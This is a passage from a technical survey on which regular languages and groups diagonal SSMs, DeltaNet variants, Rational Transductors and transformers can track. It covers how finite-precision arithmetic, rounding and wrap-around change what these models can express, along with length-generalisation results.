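The result would be obvious without the shift $\beta$, because numbers can be multiplied in any order, but the shift can make the order of updates matter. For example, the updates $-h$ and $2-h$ are half-turns about 0 and 1. Applying the first and then the second gives $h+2$, while the reverse order gives $h-2$.

Suppose a layer used these two updates for two different swaps in $S_3$. Alternating the swaps, three times each, returns all the objects to their places but moves the coordinate by 6. If the pattern continues, the coordinate grows until it can no longer be stored at finite precision. With unlimited precision, the layer could still work, since the position-wise network could reduce the displacement modulo 6.

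Shakerinava and colleagues show that a coordinate is useless for tracking a group if some input makes it drift, shrink or grow. Repeating that input enough times removes all information about the coordinate's starting value. We can choose the number of repetitions so that the group product does not change, so the network must be able to give the right answer without this coordinate. The useful coordinates can only rotate about a common centre, and such rotations commute.

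For deeper networks, the argument removes one layer at a time. The group elements compatible with layer 1's starting state form a normal subgroup, and the quotient is commutative because layer 1 only rotates. The remaining layers must track the subgroup.

#### $S_3$ in two layers

Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a program that starts with x, y, z = 0, 1, 2. It swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again.

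Let $s$ swap the values in the first two places, and let $r$ move each value one place to the right, with the last value moving to the front. Every permutation in $S_3$ can be written as $s^\alpha r^\beta$, read from left to right, where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is 0, 1 or 2. The swap of x and y is $s$, and the swap of y and z is $sr^2$.

Layer 1 multiplies its state $h^{(1)}$ by $(-1)^\alpha$. Layer 2 rotates its state by $\beta$ thirds of a turn, forwards if the new value of $h^{(1)}$ is 1 and backwards if it is −1. With $\omega = e^{2\pi i/3}$, the states are:

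| | Start | Swap x, y | Swap y, z | Swap x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(\alpha, \beta)$ | | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | $\omega^2$ | $\omega^2$ |
| x, y, z | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

The final pair $(-1, \omega^2)$ stands for $r^2$ followed by $s$, which swaps the first and third values, so the program ends with x = 2.

Training rarely finds such a solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and recorded the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy exceeded 90 percent. A one-layer AUSSM reached 1,000 for parity, 940 for counting modulo 6 and 240 for counting modulo 60. A two-layer AUSSM did not reach 100 for $S_3$ or $A_4$, though two layers are enough for both groups. A one-layer recurrent network with a nonlinear update reached 1,000 for both.

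In another experiment, training started close to the two-layer solution for $S_3$. The AUSSM then learned the task and generalised to sequences at least four times as long as those in training. This suggests that the solution is stable once training gets near it, and that the difficulty is finding it from an ordinary starting point.

### Reflections that swap coordinates

DeltaNet is the Gated DeltaNet layer from the first section without its gate $\alpha_t$, so its transition matrix is

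$$A(x_t) = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $k_t$ is a vector of length one. It multiplies the part of the state along $k_t$ by $1-\beta_t$ and leaves the rest alone. The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues double this range, so that the eigenvalue $1-\beta_t$ can be as low as −1.

When $\beta_t = 2$, the matrix is a reflection. With two coordinates and $k = (e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the standard basis vectors, it is

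$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps the two coordinates. If the state starts as (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), one layer can follow any sequence of swaps of five objects. Swaps generate all of $S_5$, so the layer can reach all 120 arrangements, although diagonal SSMs of any depth cannot track this group.

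Any permutation of $m$ objects is a product of at most $m-1$ swaps. Grazzi and colleagues use this to prove that one layer that can apply $k-1$ reflections per symbol can simulate any permutation automaton in which each symbol moves at most $k$ states.

The experiments on $S_5$ match this count. When every input was a swap or the identity, a one-layer DeltaNet with the larger range learned the task fully. With the original range, even five layers generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When each symbol encoded an arbitrary permutation, no model got whole sequences right even at length 30. Spreading each permutation over four symbols let the model apply four reflections per permutation, and a five-layer DeltaNet then worked up to about 200 symbols, or 50 permutations.

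The larger range also helped on the tasks from the previous table, again with training lengths up to 40 and test lengths up to 256. DeltaNet's score rose from 0.017 to 1.000 on parity and from 0.314 to 0.971 on modular arithmetic without brackets. Mamba's arithmetic score rose only from 0.095 to 0.241.

#### Counting with reflections

Two reflections in a row make a rotation, so a layer with two reflections per symbol can count modulo any $m$. Two layers with one reflection each can also do it. A reflection of the plane sends the angle $\theta$ to $\varphi - \theta$, where $\varphi$ depends on the mirror line. Layer 1 tracks whether the number of symbols so far is odd or even. Layer 2 adds 1 to the counter by using $\varphi = -2\pi/m$ at odd positions and $\varphi = 2\pi/m$ at even ones.

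For $m = 3$, the angle goes from 0° to −120°, then 240°, then −360°, which is the same as 0°. Reversing its sign at odd positions gives 120°, 240° and 0°, which correspond to the counts 1, 2 and 0.

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) prove that two DeltaNet layers can also track the symmetries of any regular polygon, including reflections. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle form the group $S_3$, but in their experiments DeltaNet needed three layers to learn $S_3$.

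#### Several reflections per symbol

The DeltaProduct model from the same paper applies $n_h$ reflections for each symbol, each with its own key. If the keys were identical, the product would reduce to a single DeltaNet update. One layer can track permutations that move up to $n_h + 1$ objects at a time, so $n_h = 4$ is enough for any input from $S_5$. With $n_h = 2$, a single layer learned $S_3$, and larger values of $n_h$ improved results on sequences longer than those in training.

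Some groups need fewer reflections than this count. $S_4$ is also the rotation group of a cube, and $A_5$ is the rotation group of an icosahedron. Every rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so two reflections per symbol and three coordinates are enough for either group in exact arithmetic.

### From permutations to all regular languages

An automaton may also merge some of its states while keeping others apart. Suppose we represent three states by $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and a symbol sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 but leaves state 3 alone. The corresponding matrix sends $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{2}\,e_1$ and so increases its length. Products of DeltaNet matrices cannot do this, because they never make a vector longer. (This property keeps the recurrence stable on long inputs.)

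Grazzi and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to get around the problem. In the theorem's cascade, each symbol either permutes the states of a component automaton or sends them all to the same state. A layer can implement a permutation as a product of reflections. To send all states to the same one, it sets $A$ to 0 and writes the new state through $B$. With enough reflections per symbol, a stack of such layers can therefore recognise any regular language.

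For an automaton with state set $Q$, their proof uses at most $2^{|Q|}$ layers, and they conjecture that a number linear in $|Q|$ is enough. The holonomy method supports this conjecture, because its cascade has at most $|Q|$ levels and the automata within each level can run in parallel.

If $A$ is a product of reflection-type matrices alone, setting it to 0 takes one factor for each dimension of the state, because each factor can erase only one direction. Gated DeltaNet can erase the whole state in one step by setting its gate $\alpha_t$ to 0.

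*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a 2026 proof by William Merrill and colleagues that fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet recognises every regular language if its eigenvalues can range from −1 to 1. With non-negative eigenvalues, it still recognises every star-free language.

One reflection per symbol is enough, even though a permutation of five objects can require four swaps, because the work can be spread over time. Earlier layers store the most recent inputs and divide the sequence into blocks of four symbols. The product of each block takes at most four swaps, which the last layer applies one at a time during the next block. The position-wise network then accounts for the unfinished swaps and the inputs in the current block. This requires a large lookup table, but its size does not depend on the length of the sequence.

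#### Tracking variables in code

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would learn to use reflections when trained, like language models, to predict the next token. They trained models with 280 million parameters on Python sessions in which commands permute five variables and occasional print statements show some of the values. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with up to eight between print statements.

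On sessions of 128 commands with gaps of 16, only DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 tracked the variables reliably, while a transformer and the original DeltaNet failed. In the successful model, one head in layer 12 consistently set $\beta_t$ close to 2. Restricting this head to non-negative eigenvalues greatly reduced accuracy, but restricting any other head made no difference. The trained model therefore relied on the same negative eigenvalue as the theoretical construction.

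The same paper describes a limitation of linear updates when the program's behaviour is uncertain. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2 and then prints one of them. A linear RNN can store the probability of each arrangement and set the one ruled out by the printed value to zero. But it cannot rescale the remaining probability from 1/2 to 1, because dividing by the total is not linear. The stored value therefore halves each time this happens, and in 32-bit arithmetic it reaches zero after 150 rounds.

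### The completeness claim of Rational Transductors

A Rational Transductor is a transformer with an added linear recurrence $h_t = M_{x_t}h_{t-1}$. In the main design, the matrices depend only on the input symbols, and every transformer layer receives the state $h_t$. *Rational Transductors* also describes a stacked version, in which each recurrence can depend on the output of earlier layers.

The paper's completeness theorem uses the stacked version to build a Krohn–Rhodes cascade. Heads with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, track the simple groups. Heads with stochastic matrices, whose columns are non-negative and sum to 1, implement the resets. The feedforward networks compute the input to each level from the states of earlier levels.

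The conclusion that this architecture can simulate every finite automaton is correct, but the theorem states the decomposition too restrictively, with all the groups in one block and all the resets in another. A cascade of this form has Krohn–Rhodes complexity at most 1, while the monoid of all 27 maps on three states has complexity 2. In general, the decomposition has to alternate between groups and resets, which the stacked architecture allows.

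As stated in the proof, one stochastic head can simulate an automaton directly by using one coordinate for each state and moving a single 1 between them, so completeness does not require a cascade. The matrix that merges states 1 and 2 in the earlier example is stochastic, even though it can make a vector longer. This simulation shows that the main design is complete too, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the mixture of orthogonal and stochastic heads is algebraically necessary for the regular languages.

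The paper's formula for orthogonal matrices, the Cayley transform, also complicates parity because it produces only rotations and never gives an eigenvalue of exactly −1. The paper suggests adding a third dimension so that a half-turn can swap two coordinates, but a half-turn has −1 as an eigenvalue, so the plain formula can only approach it. A quarter-turn in two dimensions avoids the problem. After an even number of quarter-turns, the state (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and after an odd number it becomes (0, 1) or (0, −1). The transformer can then determine parity from which coordinate is zero.

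### Compute cost and parallel training

All these recurrences have linear updates, which can be merged in pairs during training, taking about 20 rounds for a million symbols. Nonlinear updates generally do not combine into a compact form, so nonlinear recurrent networks usually process the symbols one at a time.

Each merge multiplies two transition matrices, so the amount of computation depends on their form. Multiplying two diagonal matrices with 32 coordinates takes 32 multiplications, while the standard method for two dense ones takes 32,768. Rational Transductors generally have dense matrices, so the paper uses states with only 4 to 32 dimensions. DeltaNet avoids dense matrices during training by processing the sequence in chunks. The product of $C$ of its transition matrices differs from the identity by a matrix of rank at most $C$, which the implementation can store as a small set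 of vectors.

| Design | Groups one layer can track | One-step reset of the whole state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | None | Yes | Baseline for diagonal models |
| Mamba, multipliers from −1 to 1 | $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and its products | Yes | Same as Mamba |
| AUSSM | All commutative groups | No | Memory close to Mamba's, more computation |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | Any permutation group, if each input is a swap or the identity | Only for a one-dimensional state | Same as DeltaNet |
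| DeltaProduct | Any permutation group, if each input moves at most $n_h+1$ objects | If $n_h$ is at least the state's dimension | About $n_h$ times the recurrence cost of DeltaNet |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | As for DeltaNet | Yes | Same as Gated DeltaNet |
| Rational Transductor, stochastic head | All groups | Yes | Dense matrix products |

Stacking recurrences adds sequential steps, because each layer needs the output of the one below. With $L$ layers and $T$ symbols, the number of steps grows as $L\log T$. The main design of Rational Transductors computes its recurrence once for all layers, which reduces the growth to $L + \log T$. For 48 layers and a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, that is about 68 steps instead of 960.

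Extending the eigenvalue range adds no computation, but it has had mixed effects on language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet with the larger range at 1.3 billion parameters without instability. Its loss on general text was slightly higher than the original DeltaNet's, but it predicted code and mathematics better. Some newer designs still use only positive eigenvalues. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, KronLSTM, for long inputs. The paper notes that a larger step size would produce negative eigenvalues, but KronLSTM keeps the step size below 1, where the proof that its memory stays bounded applies.

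## How number formats change the answer

In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation a computer program can. William Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks recognise only regular languages. The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about the numbers inside the network.

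*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that Siegelmann and Sontag let a number have as many digits as it needs, so a few neurons can hold the entire tape of a Turing machine. For example, the number 0.314 can represent a stack with the digits 3, 1 and 4. Dividing it by 10 and adding 0.2 puts a 2 on top and gives 0.2314. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 2 removes the 2. Two such stacks can hold the tape, one for each side of the machine's reading head.

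The proof also assumes that the network can run for as long as the machine it simulates, whereas networks in practice take a fixed number of steps per symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) identifies unlimited precision and unlimited time as the two assumptions that separate the Turing-complete networks from the finite-state ones.

With a fixed number of bits, the network is a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each have at most $2^{kD}$ combinations of values, which is 65,536 for two 8-bit numbers. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) proves that a recurrent network with 11 neurons of unlimited precision is Turing-complete, while a network of the same kind with bounded precision needs $n+1$ neurons to simulate an automaton with $n$ states.

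### From arithmetic to a monoid

Counting states shows that a fixed-precision network recognises only regular languages, but not which ones. Nowak and colleagues identify those languages by starting from the network's arithmetic.

A finite-precision analysis specifies a set of values, the basic operations, and a rule that rounds every result back into the set. It also specifies the order of operations, because rounding can make the order matter. In 32-bit floating point, the numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Therefore $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ is 0, while $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ is 1. The network must also finish each update before it starts the next. Merging updates in pairs, which makes linear recurrences fast to train, breaks this condition in floating point. A model can therefore reach slightly different states in training than when it reads the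 same string one symbol at a time.

Once the arithmetic is fixed, each layer is a finite machine. Each possible input defines a map from the layer's set of states to itself, and these maps generate the layer's transition monoid. Suppose a layer stores an integer from 0 to 3 and adds 1 for each letter a it reads. The same update formula gives different monoids depending on how the hardware handles overflow. If the hardware clamps results, so that anything above 3 becomes 3, the monoid consists of "stay", "add 1", "add 2" and "go to 3". It is aperiodic, because a fourth a has no effect after three. If results wrap around, so that 3 + 1 = 0, the monoid also has four maps, but they form the group $\mathbb{Z}_4$.

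The next step combines the layers. The input to layer 2 depends on the symbol and the state of layer 1, so the network is a cascade, and its transition monoid lies inside the wreath product of the layers' monoids. If the network recognises a language with syntactic monoid $M$, then

$$M \prec M_1 \wr M_2 \wr \cdots \wr M_k,$$

where $M_i$ is the monoid of layer $i$. When computing $M_i$, one only has to count the inputs that the layers below can actually produce.

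This condition is useful for proving impossibility, because any simple group that divides $M$ must divide the monoid of some layer. If every layer clamps like the one above, no layer's monoid contains a nontrivial group, so no stack of these layers recognises parity. Proving that a network can recognise a language requires a construction, because the wreath product usually contains many maps that the network can't produce. The framework also doesn't cover whether training finds the right weights.

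### One SSM, two kinds of number

Nowak and colleagues apply the method to diagonal SSMs with real multipliers that depend on the input. We already know that with non-negative multipliers in floating point, every update preserves order, so the layers are aperiodic and cannot count modulo any number greater than 1.

A negative multiplier reverses order, so any sequence of updates to a coordinate either preserves order or reverses it. The only permutations of a finite ordered set that preserve or reverse order are the identity and the full reversal, so a group in one coordinate has at most two elements. This agrees with the earlier limits for real multipliers, under which stacks of layers can count modulo powers of two, with one layer for each factor of 2, but not modulo 3.

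#### Wrap-around

Unsigned integers in hardware usually wrap around, so a non-negative multiplier can act as a negative one. With 8 bits, arithmetic is modulo 256, and multiplying by 255 is equivalent to multiplying by −1. Starting from 1, the first multiplication by 255 gives 255, and the second gives 65,025, which is 254 × 256 + 1 and is therefore stored as 1. A coordinate that is multiplied by 255 for each symbol 1 and by 1 for each symbol 0 therefore tracks the parity of the number of 1s.

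Nowak and colleagues get parity from addition instead. In their example, which uses 4-bit integers, the multiplier stays at 1 and each symbol 1 adds 8 to the state. The state starts at 15, goes to 7 after the first 1 and returns to 15 after the second.

The same idea works for the running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even". An a adds 8, and a b uses the multiplier 0 to return the state to 0:

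| Symbol | start | a | a | b | a | b | a | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, modulo 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The final 8 stands for "odd", so the network rejects the string. Non-negative multipliers cannot do this in floating point.

#### Which moduli?

According to the paper's abstract, unsigned integers allow counters with any even modulus, but the proofs establish this only for powers of two. With 8 bits, adding 1 counts modulo 256 and adding 64 counts modulo 4, but no choice of multiplier and shift counts modulo 6.

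The updates $z \mapsto az + b$ that permute the 256 values are the ones with odd $a$. These 128 × 256 = $2^{15}$ updates form a group, and since 3 does not divide its size, no element has order 3. Updates with even $a$ don't help, because applying the same one eight times sends every value to the same place. So $\mathbb{Z}_3$ does not divide the monoid of any coordinate, and stacking layers cannot create it. A counter modulo 6 contains a counter modulo 3, so it is impossible too. A corollary in the paper rules out every modulus that is not a power of two.

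With either unsigned integers or floating-point numbers with negative multipliers, a model can therefore recognize a language only if the size of every group in the language's monoid is a power of two. The two formats differ in the depth they need. Counting modulo 256 takes one layer with 8-bit integers and eight in floating point.

Converting Mamba to integers does not necessarily let it count. Machine-learning software often clamps integers instead of wrapping them, and clamping preserves order. The argument for floating point then still applies, so the converted model remains limited to star-free languages.

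#### When clamping makes a linear update nonlinear

Clamping can also add expressive power, depending on where it happens. Suppose the hardware clamps every intermediate result to the range −7 to 7, and an update ends by subtracting 7 and then adding 7. In exact arithmetic these two steps cancel. With clamping, subtracting 7 from −3 gives −10, which clamps to −7, and adding 7 gives 0. The value 4 becomes −3 and then 4 again. The two steps replace negative values with 0 and leave other values unchanged, which is the ReLU function, a common nonlinearity in neural networks.

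Nowak and colleagues use this trick to turn a linear recurrence with a fixed dense matrix into a ReLU network, and they cite a proof by Korsky and Berwick (2019) that such networks can simulate every finite automaton. This is consistent with the circuit bound on SSMs with a fixed matrix, because that bound assumes the update is actually linear. The formula alone does not show whether it is. Quantised hardware typically adds up a matrix product in a wider register and clamps only when it converts the result back to the narrower format. If it also added the two constants in the wider register, they would cancel and the ReLU would disappear.

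### How rounding lets Gated DeltaNet count

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a Gated DeltaNet that recognises $(aa)^*$, the strings of a's with even length, with $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet has no negative eigenvalues when $\beta_t$ stays in this range, so by the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues it should be unable to recognise parity, even on strings that contain only 1s.

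The construction stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds every product to the nearest multiple. For each a, it uses $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the key $k = (-3/5,\, 4/5)$. The transition matrix $A = I - kk^\top$ then sends a state $(x, y)$ to

$$\left(\frac{16x + 12y}{25},\; \frac{12x + 9y}{25}\right).$$

The state alternates between (9, 8)/25 and (10, 7)/25. The table leaves out the common factor 1/25 and shows each product before and after rounding:

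| State | New first coordinate | New second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 5.76 + 3.84 → 6 + 4 = 10 | 4.32 + 2.88 → 4 + 3 = 7 |
| (10, 7) | 6.4 + 3.36 → 6 + 3 = 9 | 4.8 + 2.52 → 5 + 3 = 8 |

The difference between the coordinates is 1 in one state and 3 in the other, so a threshold can separate the two states. The paper also gives a version for numbers with two decimal places. The language models Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash helped find the constructions, which are easy to check by hand.

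#### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Grazzi and colleagues assume exact multiplication. The matrix $A$ is a projection that removes the part of the state along $k$, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. In exact arithmetic, the state (9, 8) moves to (9.6, 7.2) and stays there. With rounding, the state can't reach (9.6, 7.2) because that point is not on the grid, and it instead alternates between two nearby grid points.

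Rounding cannot make a diagonal model swap two states in this way. Each coordinate of a diagonal model evolves separately, and one of any two different values is larger, so an update that preserves order cannot swap them. The rounded update above also preserves order, in that increasing either coordinate of the old state never decreases a coordinate of the new one. But it can still swap (9, 8) and (10, 7), because neither is larger in both coordinates.

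Small changes to the arithmetic can break the construction. If the layer adds the exact products and rounds only the sum, (9, 8) goes to (10, 7), which then goes to (9.76, 7.32) and rounds back to (10, 7), so the alternation stops after one step. It also stops there if the layer computes the update as $h - k(k^\top h)$, which avoids forming the matrix. The proof covers fixed-point numbers with denominators 25 and 100, and the paper gives no version for the binary floating-point formats that language models normally use.

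Where this construction works, it recognises more than $(aa)^*$. A symbol with $\beta = 0$ leaves the state unchanged, so adding such a symbol to the alphabet lets the same layer recognise parity. The gate $\alpha$ extends the construction to the running example. When the layer reads b, it erases the state by setting $\alpha = 0$ and writes the value 12/25 under the key (4/5, 3/5). The result is (9.6, 7.2)/25, which rounds to (10, 7)/25 and can represent "even".

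#### Counting with exact arithmetic

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also shows that, with exact arithmetic, a linear RNN whose matrices have only non-negative eigenvalues can still behave periodically. Suppose an a replaces the state $(x, y)$ with $(x + y,\, y)$, and a b replaces it with $(x,\, y - x)$. Both updates are linear, with matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1. But reading ab applies the product of the two matrices, and six repetitions return every vector to its starting point. From (1, 0), the state after each ab is (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. A linear RNN with these matrices can therefore recognise $(abab)^*$, which is not star-free, and it needs no rounding because all the numbers are small integers.

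Grazzi and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it concerns one symbol repeated many times, and repeating $a$ alone never brings back (0, 1). DeltaNet with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 cannot use this trick. Each of its matrices either leaves a vector unchanged or shortens it, so in exact arithmetic their product cannot carry a vector through a cycle.

#### The model's exact class is unknown

By Theorem 1 of the same paper, fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues can solve the word problem for every aperiodic monoid and for some solvable monoids that are not aperiodic. In the aperiodic case, one layer implements a flip-flop by using the same key for every write. Setting $\beta = 1$ replaces the stored value, and setting $\beta = 0$ keeps it. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a stack of such layers can handle any aperiodic monoid. The $(aa)^*$ construction gives the non-aperiodic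 examples.

The paper later says that this model "is limited to aperiodic problems", which contradicts its own theorem. The model's exact class is unknown. It lies above the star-free languages, but nobody has shown whether rounding can also produce a counter modulo 3 or a group such as $A_5$. It is also unknown whether more precision would help. The paper proves only that if a component could reduce whole numbers modulo each prime, then a hybrid of that component, Gated DeltaNet and log-precision softmax attention would solve the word problem for every solvable monoid.

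### The order of summation in attention

Softmax attention at fixed precision recognises the R-trivial languages if the order of summation has no effect. In floating point the order does affect the result, and *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) works out the consequences for transformers with a causal mask and no position encodings.

For a given query, an attention head can read the string from left to right while keeping two running sums. The denominator is the sum of the weights, and the numerator is the sum of the weighted values. The output is their quotient, the numerator divided by the denominator. As we saw earlier, the denominator eventually stops changing at fixed precision. The numerator can still change after that, because values can have either sign.

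This lets the head forget, which an exact sum cannot do. In 32-bit floating point, $2^{25} + 1$ rounds to $2^{25}$. Suppose every symbol has weight 1 and the values are as follows:

| Value read | 1 | 0 | $2^{25}$ | $-2^{25}$ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator, exact | 1 | 1 | $2^{25}+1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Numerator, 32-bit | 1 | 1 | $2^{25}$ | 0 | 0 |

Adding the large value to the stored 1 gives just the large value, and adding its negative then leaves 0. Reading 1 next would store a 1 again. The head therefore has the three operations of a flip-flop: "keep" takes one input symbol, "set to 0" takes two in sequence, and "set to 1" takes three. A flip-flop is not R-trivial, so this head goes beyond the class that order-independent arithmetic allows.

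However, it cannot count. Adding a fixed number and then rounding preserves order, so if the head reads the same string repeatedly, both sums eventually stop changing from one repetition to the next. Every head is therefore aperiodic, and the transformer recognises only star-free languages.

The paper concludes that these transformers recognise all the star-free languages if the functions between layers can be arbitrary.

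This half of the result is less certain than the upper bound. Each write in the flip-flop above takes two or three inputs, but a language may supply only one symbol per write, and the proof does not show how a layer would make several additions at once. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* concludes only that attention computed in this way can recognise some star-free languages that are not R-trivial.

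A small change to the head removes the extra power. If the head skips every term too small to change the denominator, the numerator stops changing when the denominator does, and the transformer is again limited to R-trivial languages. Summing from right to left instead limits it to the reversals of these languages. For example, "the first symbol is b" is an R-trivial language, and its reversal is "the last symbol is b".

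Rounding can give a transformer information about the order of its input even when it has neither a causal mask nor position encodings. In exact arithmetic, such a transformer is permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering its input only reorders its outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) proves that this is no longer true in floating point. It also proves that floating-point transformers cannot represent some permutation-equivariant functions on long inputs.

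Hardware need not add numbers from left to right. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) describes a sum by its reduction order, the sequence in which the system picks pairs of numbers and replaces each pair with its rounded sum. Four numbers have 18 reduction orders, including left-to-right addition.

### What a claim about expressivity must specify

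"Finite precision" is not a sufficient description. Sarrof and colleagues use the term although they leave the integer part unlimited, while *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* limits the integer part too. A complete claim about what an architecture can recognise specifies:

- the values a number can take, and whether their range or precision grows with the length of the input
- what happens on overflow: infinity, clamping, wrap-around or an error value
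- the rounding rule, and whether rounding follows every product or only the final sum
- the order of operations within an update or an attention sum, and whether updates run strictly one after another
- the weights the design allows, such as the sign of the multipliers and whether they depend on the input
- the information about positions that the network receives
- where the network's answer is read, at the last symbol or at an end marker
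- whether one network handles all lengths or each length has its own.

No single stack of diagonal layers with non-negative multipliers, such as Mamba's, can recognise parity on strings of every length if the network uses a fixed floating-point format, rounds after each multiplication and addition, and completes its updates in order.

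## Which regular languages transformers extend to longer inputs

A single attention layer can implement a reset, but transformers trained on resets make mistakes that much smaller recurrent networks avoid. Training may find weights that work on the training strings but fail on longer ones. A precise theory now describes when this happens for regular languages and transformers without position encodings. Like the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, it uses cascades, but it builds them from different components.

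### A memory of one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested the reset directly in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They introduced the flip-flop language, in which each "read" must return the last bit written. Sarrof and colleagues later tested Mamba on this language.

The training strings had 256 instructions, about 80 percent of them "ignore" and 10 percent each "write" and "read". One test set raised the share of "ignore" to 98 percent, so that writes came about 100 instructions apart instead of 10. The other lowered it to 10 percent, which gave about 115 writes per string instead of 26. The test strings were no longer than the training strings, and each could have occurred in training. But long gaps between writes were rare in the training data, where only about one write in 38,000 was followed by 100 instructions without another write.

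The study covered 10,625 transformers. The standard model, with six layers and 19 million parameters, made no errors on 26,508 reads from the training distribution. On the two harder sets, with about 350,000 reads each, most transformers made occasional errors. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and larger models were not consistently better. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had only 133,000 parameters and trained for a twentieth as many steps.

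Some changes to the training method cut errors by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but none removed them reliably. Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs made no errors. Training can therefore find an accurate reset if the data cover the rare cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested language models of the time on an English version, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, even for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that frontier models now do well on tasks with overwritten variables.

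#### Why attention misses the last write

One possible cause is that softmax spreads its weight over more positions as the string grows. If all scores lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, then no position among $T$ can receive a weight above

$$\frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-2\sigma}}.$$

For $\sigma = 5$, this limit falls from 97.7 percent at 512 positions to 50 percent at about 22,000. The spread is harmless if the ignored positions contribute nothing to the average, but the other writes do contribute, which may explain the errors on strings with many writes.

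Sharper attention can still settle on the wrong position. If the position encoding is a number proportional to the position, the score that position $i$ gives position $j$ includes a term $c \cdot ij$, where $c$ depends on the weights. On long enough inputs, a positive $c$ makes the latest symbol outscore the last write, even if that symbol is an "ignore", and a negative $c$ makes an early write outscore a later one. A single-layer model can therefore be right at every length only if $c$ is exactly zero, though a small nonzero value may cause no errors at the training lengths.

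Liu and colleagues observed such a drift in a one-layer model trained on 500 symbols. On a string of 834 symbols with two writes near the start, the model at first attended to the correct write, but towards the end it attended to recent symbols that carried no information.

### C-RASP, a language of counting

Transformers do extend some other regular languages to longer strings. Researchers describe these languages with C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far at which some condition holds, and compare sums of such counts with constants. It can also combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". This program recognises $(ab)^*$, with `#[...]` standing for a count:

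```
h      = #[a] - #[b]
ok     = (h = 0) or (h = 1)
errors = #[not ok]
accept = (errors = 0) and (h = 0)
```

On the string abba it computes:

| Symbol | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ok | yes | yes | no | yes |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has as many a's as b's, but the program rejects it because of the error at position 3.

Attention suits such programs because a network can compare counts without computing them. If each a has value 1 and each b has value −1, an averaging head outputs $h/t$ after $t$ symbols, where $h$ is the number of a's minus the number of b's. This output has the same sign as $h$. To compare $h$ with 1, the network can subtract $1/t$, which another head can compute. The same few operations work at every length, unlike the lookup table in the parity construction.

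*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. The theorem concerns an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as training on longer and longer strings and producing transformers that converge to a single algorithm. Gradient descent need not behave this way, so the evidence that the result applies to real training comes from experiments. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers in the 2024 paper's experiments generalised on the algorithmic problems and formal languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the others.

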